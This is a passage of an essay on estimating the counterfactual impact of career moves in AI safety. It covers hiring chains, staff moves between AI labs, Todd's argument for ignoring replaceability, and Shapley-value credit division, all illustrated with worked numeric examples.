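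For recent moves between AI companies, mostly only the first step in the chain is public. Andrea Vallone founded OpenAI's Model Policy team and led its research on how models should respond to users who show signs of emotional dependence or mental health problems. In January 2026 she joined Anthropic's alignment team, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team*. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, took over her old team, then left in July. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* reports that OpenAI then merged its safety and research teams under Mia Glaese and made Saachi Jain interim head of safety systems while it looked for a permanent one. The work seems to have passed to people already at OpenAI, at least at first, and it is unclear whether anyone outside the company got a job because Vallone left.

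A month after Vallone's move, Dylan Scandinaro went the other way, leaving AI safety work at Anthropic to become OpenAI's head of preparedness. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI had reassigned an earlier head, Aleksander Madry, in 2024 and was advertising the post in December 2025. The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety* quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, calling Scandinaro "by far the best candidate". If that is accurate, the gain at the first link was large, but a chief executive would probably praise a new hire publicly even if the runner-up were nearly as good. There seems to be no public record of who, if anyone, took over Scandinaro's work at Anthropic.

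Employers also abolish posts instead of refilling them. Gizmodo lists the departures of OpenAI's safety leaders since 2024. The Superalignment team dissolved when Jan Leike left in May 2024. The Mission Alignment team, which seems to have succeeded it, disbanded in February 2026. Its former leader, Joshua Achiam, became chief futurist and then resigned in July. These cases make 100 percent a poor default estimate of the chance that a large company will refill a senior safety post, though some members of those teams may have kept working on safety.

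The estimate also depends on how long the hire stays. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) notes that the company's head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, left after less than a year. If Karl stayed at the nonprofit for only a year, the months of vacancy he left behind would cancel half of the gain from hiring him.

Some hires move people between organizations that are both short of staff. METR's *Ajeya Cotra* describes a member of its technical staff who in 2024 led the technical AI safety program at Coefficient Giving, a large funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. METR has trouble finding enough good people, and so does Coefficient Giving, which says it routinely hires fewer grantmakers than planned. When a strong candidate turns it down, it usually ends up with one fewer grantmaker, not a slightly worse one. A departure from such an employer may therefore leave a gap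 for a long time.

In other cases it isn't clear what refilling the post would mean. Carlsmith led a team at Open Philanthropy that investigated the big questions behind the funder's priorities, such as how soon transformative AI might arrive. He left to help design the character of Anthropic's AI model, Claude (Carlsmith, 2025, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*). Someone else could lead that team, but much of his work there was his own research, and a successor would presumably write about something else.

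### Finding the numbers

Most of the inputs come from three questions, and somebody usually knows at least part of the answer.

| Question | Who might know | What it changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What would the employer do without this candidate? | The hiring manager | Ruth adds 25.5 if the nonprofit would hire Karl, and 100 if it would leave the post empty |
| Where will the runner-up go? | The runner-up | Ruth adds 5 if Karl gives up on the field, 25.5 if he displaces Lena, and 81 if he fills a university post that would have stayed empty |
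| Will the old employer refill the post? | The old employer | Karl's move adds 19 if it won't, and 44.5 or 74.5 if it will |

Ruth would probably do better to ask the hiring manager what happened the last two times a first choice said no than to ask what would happen if she did. A manager who wants her to accept has a reason to say that nobody else would do, but would find it harder to embellish past events. Ruth would learn a lot even from two cases, for example if the nonprofit hired the runner-up once and abandoned the search once.

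Some employers put a money value on a good hire, but these figures are less useful than they seem. A commenter on the EA Forum noticed that effective altruist organizations don't all treat replaceability the same way when they estimate this value. One may compare the hire with the next candidate, and another with leaving the job unfilled. Ruth would have to ask which comparison an employer had used.

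The answers will rarely be certain, so the estimate should be a range of outcomes with a probability for each. For Karl's move, someone might think that the university has an 80 percent chance of replacing him and that the think tank, if it loses Lena, has a 70 percent chance of replacing her. The post then has a 20 percent chance of adding 19, a 24 percent chance of adding 44.5 and a 56 percent chance of adding 74.5. The weighted average is about 56.

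A funder should see all of this and not just the 56, which isn't one of the possible results. It also helps to say which assumption matters most, which here is whether the university replaces Karl. The average is 65.5 if it does and 19 if it doesn't, so the funder should call the professor to ask about it. If the professor says that a university hiring freeze is about to start, there is little point in refining anything else.

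Ruth can do the same for her own decision. If she thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the nonprofit would leave the post empty without her and a 70 percent chance of the usual chain, her expected contribution is 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 25.5, or about 48.

### Todd's case for leaving it out

Todd would probably tell Ruth not to bother with most of this. In his conversation with Koehler and colleagues, he said he had kept very rough notes on analyzing replaceability for many years without getting them ready to publish. He went through the analysis partly to show how complicated it is, hoping to discourage people from relying on it.

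He starts from what he calls the replaceability factor, which is net impact divided by direct impact. Ruth's is 25.5 percent. (As Koehler pointed out, this is upside down, because the most replaceable people have the lowest factor.) Todd thinks four things determine the factor:

1. Diminishing returns. One more doctor in Britain makes about 100,001, and the first 100,000 are already treating the sickest patients. The extra doctor therefore does much less good than the average one. In a very small organization the returns may increase instead, because more people can specialize.
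2. Supply and demand. Todd guessed that the effect of one more worker on pay and hiring gives a factor of 0.5 on average, which Koehler called "suspiciously convenient". A young, fast-growing organization is an exception. If it could use a thousand people and has only 50, nobody it hires may be replaceable for years.
3. Impact that pay doesn't reflect. Some surgeons are much better than others on the same salary scale, so a hospital that gets one of them receives something extra that it isn't paying for.
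4. Spillovers, meaning whatever the displaced people do next, perhaps in another industry.

The last of these is the chain itself, and the first three affect its terms. Diminishing returns lower the weight of an extra post, supply and demand change the chance that the chain ends in a new post, and differences that pay doesn't reflect widen the gaps between neighboring candidates.

After listing these considerations, Todd argued that people choosing a career should mostly ignore them. He thought the correction was small next to the other uncertainties and hard to work out in a particular case, whereas more useful experience is plainly better than less. His organization's ordinary advice also includes some of the correction already, because someone with an unusually good fit for a job is probably well ahead of the next candidate, and people are hard to replace in a field that is short of skills.

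The EA Forum writer who proposed the replacement view tentatively disagreed. The writer accepted that personal fit and the importance of the problem matter more than replaceability, but thought that people had partly dropped it because it was difficult. Those people still make decisions, the writer argued, so they must be using some other rule, and nobody knows what it is. The writer worried that someone who compares themselves only with the next person in line might turn down important work in a crowded field for less important work that nobody else would do.

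The writer also tested whether personal fit can stand in for replaceability by adding a rule to the simulation that compares people with the average candidate. This rule chose the wrong field in at least 30 percent of runs when one field had more talented people, and in at least 17 percent when one field had fewer applicants per job. The writer suggested that people should perhaps judge their fit against the weakest person who gets in instead of the average candidate.

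Which side is right depends on the jobs Ruth is comparing. If she has offers for two junior research posts with hundreds of applicants each, her factor will be low for both, and multiplying both by roughly a quarter doesn't change which is better. Todd's advice works in that case and saves her a lot of guessing.

It fails when the factors differ. Suppose her other offer is a post with a weight of only 0.4 that would stay empty without her. Her direct impact would be 100 at the nonprofit and 40 in the other post, but she would add only 25.5 at the nonprofit and all 40 in the other post. And if she already held the university post and Karl would replace her there, moving to the nonprofit would add just 1. A factor that can range from 1 to 100 percent is a large correction, and an applicant can often tell roughly which kind of case she is in. 80,000 Hours itself says that skilled jobs often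 stay empty when someone turns them down, so she needs to find out whether that would happen with the jobs she is considering.

Uncertainty is also a weak reason to leave the chain out. Ignoring it means assuming that the factor is the same everywhere, which is as much a guess as any of the numbers above. Someone on the EA Forum asked how people who haven't considered the displacement chain can know that working for an effective altruist organization is the better choice. Todd's argument is also about choosing a career, so it gives a funder no reason to ignore the difference between 19 and 74.5.

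### Who gets the credit

Once Ruth, her employer and her funder have all worked out their net impact, it is tempting to add the results together. That doesn't work. In Ruth's example, the field produces 218.5 in total, and these are the amounts it would lose if one participant were missing:

| Missing | Loss |
| --- | --- |
| Ruth | 25.5 |
| Karl | 20.5 |
| Lena | 12.5 |
| Omar | 0 |
| The nonprofit post | 91 |
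| The university post | 71 |
| The think tank post | 42.5 |

The figures for the four people add up to only 58.5, so most of the output seems not to be due to any of them. With the three posts included, the sum is 263, which is more than the field produces. The arithmetic is correct, but each figure measures the effect of removing one participant while all the others remain. Those situations can't all occur at once, so the figures needn't add up to the field's output.

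In an example from 80,000 Hours, Amy gives a drowning person CPR while Bob calls an ambulance. The person would have died if either had not helped. If we measure each helper's impact by what would have happened without them, Amy and Bob each saved a life, although only one life was saved. This measure can also undercount. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, so by this measure neither made any difference.

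The usual repair is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced to divide the gains from cooperation. *Shapley values* (2019) recommends it to people who want to do good. The idea is to imagine the participants arriving one at a time, credit each with whatever the total rises by when they arrive, and average over every possible order of arrival. With n participants, the share of participant i is

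φᵢ = Σ [s!(n − s − 1)!/n!] × [V(S with i) − V(S)].

The sum runs over every group S that doesn't include i. V(S) is what that group could produce alone, and s is the number of participants in it. The fraction is the chance that exactly the members of S arrive before i.

Take only the nonprofit, Ruth and Karl, and assume that whoever isn't hired does nothing useful. There are six orders:

| Order of arrival | Nonprofit | Ruth | Karl |
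| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nonprofit, Ruth, Karl | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Nonprofit, Karl, Ruth | 0 | 5 | 95 |
| Ruth, nonprofit, Karl | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Karl, nonprofit, Ruth | 95 | 5 | 0 |
| Ruth, Karl, nonprofit | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Karl, Ruth, nonprofit | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 65.8 | 18.3 | 15.8 |

The shares add up to the total of 100, apart from rounding, as Shapley values always do. Two participants who contribute the same always get the same share, and someone who never adds anything gets nothing. But Karl, who didn't get the job, receives nearly as much credit as Ruth, who did the work. He gets it for being available, since the nonprofit could have managed almost as well with him.

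With more applicants, most of the credit goes to whoever created the job. If n equally good people apply and would otherwise be idle, the employer gets n/(n + 1) of the value and each applicant gets 1/(n(n + 1)). For three applicants, that is 75 percent for the employer and about 8.3 percent for each applicant, as *Shapley values* also finds. For six, it is 85.7 and 2.4 percent, though *Shapley values* mistakenly gives these figures for seven. Each applicant's net impact is zero in both cases, so the Shapley value gives them slightly more credit.

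These shares are useful for looking back on results. Suppose a training program, a career adviser, a funder and an employer each spend $50,000 on placing a new researcher, and the placement would have failed if any one of them had dropped out. Each can truthfully report that it added a researcher for $50,000. A donor who relies on that figure will underestimate the cost of adding another, because the four together spent $200,000. If each claims a quarter of a researcher for its $50,000, the reports give the correct cost of $200,000 per researcher.

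Estimates of net impact are riskier as a guide to what to do next. In an example from the same post, a joint project needs $1,000 from each of two donors and is worth 15, while each donor could instead fund a separate project worth 10. Each donor's share of the joint project is only 7.5, so Shapley values favor the separate projects, which are worth 20 in total. Two donors who each looked only at their net impact could get stuck in the joint project, because once both are in it, either one's leaving would lose the 15 and add only 10.

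But if the other donor has already paid and can't get the money back, completing the joint project adds 15 and the alternative adds only 10. Someone who still counted the joint project as 7.5 would choose the alternative and do 5 less good. A commenter on the EA Forum raised this objection and traced it to the philosopher Derek Parfit, who had argued against judging acts by their share of a total. Others replied that a correct calculation treats money already spent as fixed, and that funders who meet again every year do react to each other's choices. Both replies seem right, but the first concedes most of the objection, because a correctly calculated Shapley value equals net impact when nobody else's choice is still open.

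That is closer to Ruth's position. The nonprofit and the university will react to what she does rather than decide with her, so she should use her net impact and leave the credit for later.

Shapley values are also hard to calculate. The three posts and four people in Ruth's example can form 128 groups, counting the empty one, and someone would have to estimate what each group could produce alone. With 20 participants there are more than a million groups. A computer can sample some of the orders, but it can't supply the estimates, and hardly anyone could say what AI safety would produce with only the think tank, Lena and Omar in it.

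Ruth's share of the credit also depends on who counts as a participant. If she is the only possible candidate and the nonprofit counts as one participant, each gets half. If the nonprofit's funder and her manager count separately, and the job couldn't exist without both, there are four participants and her share falls to a quarter, although she does the same work.
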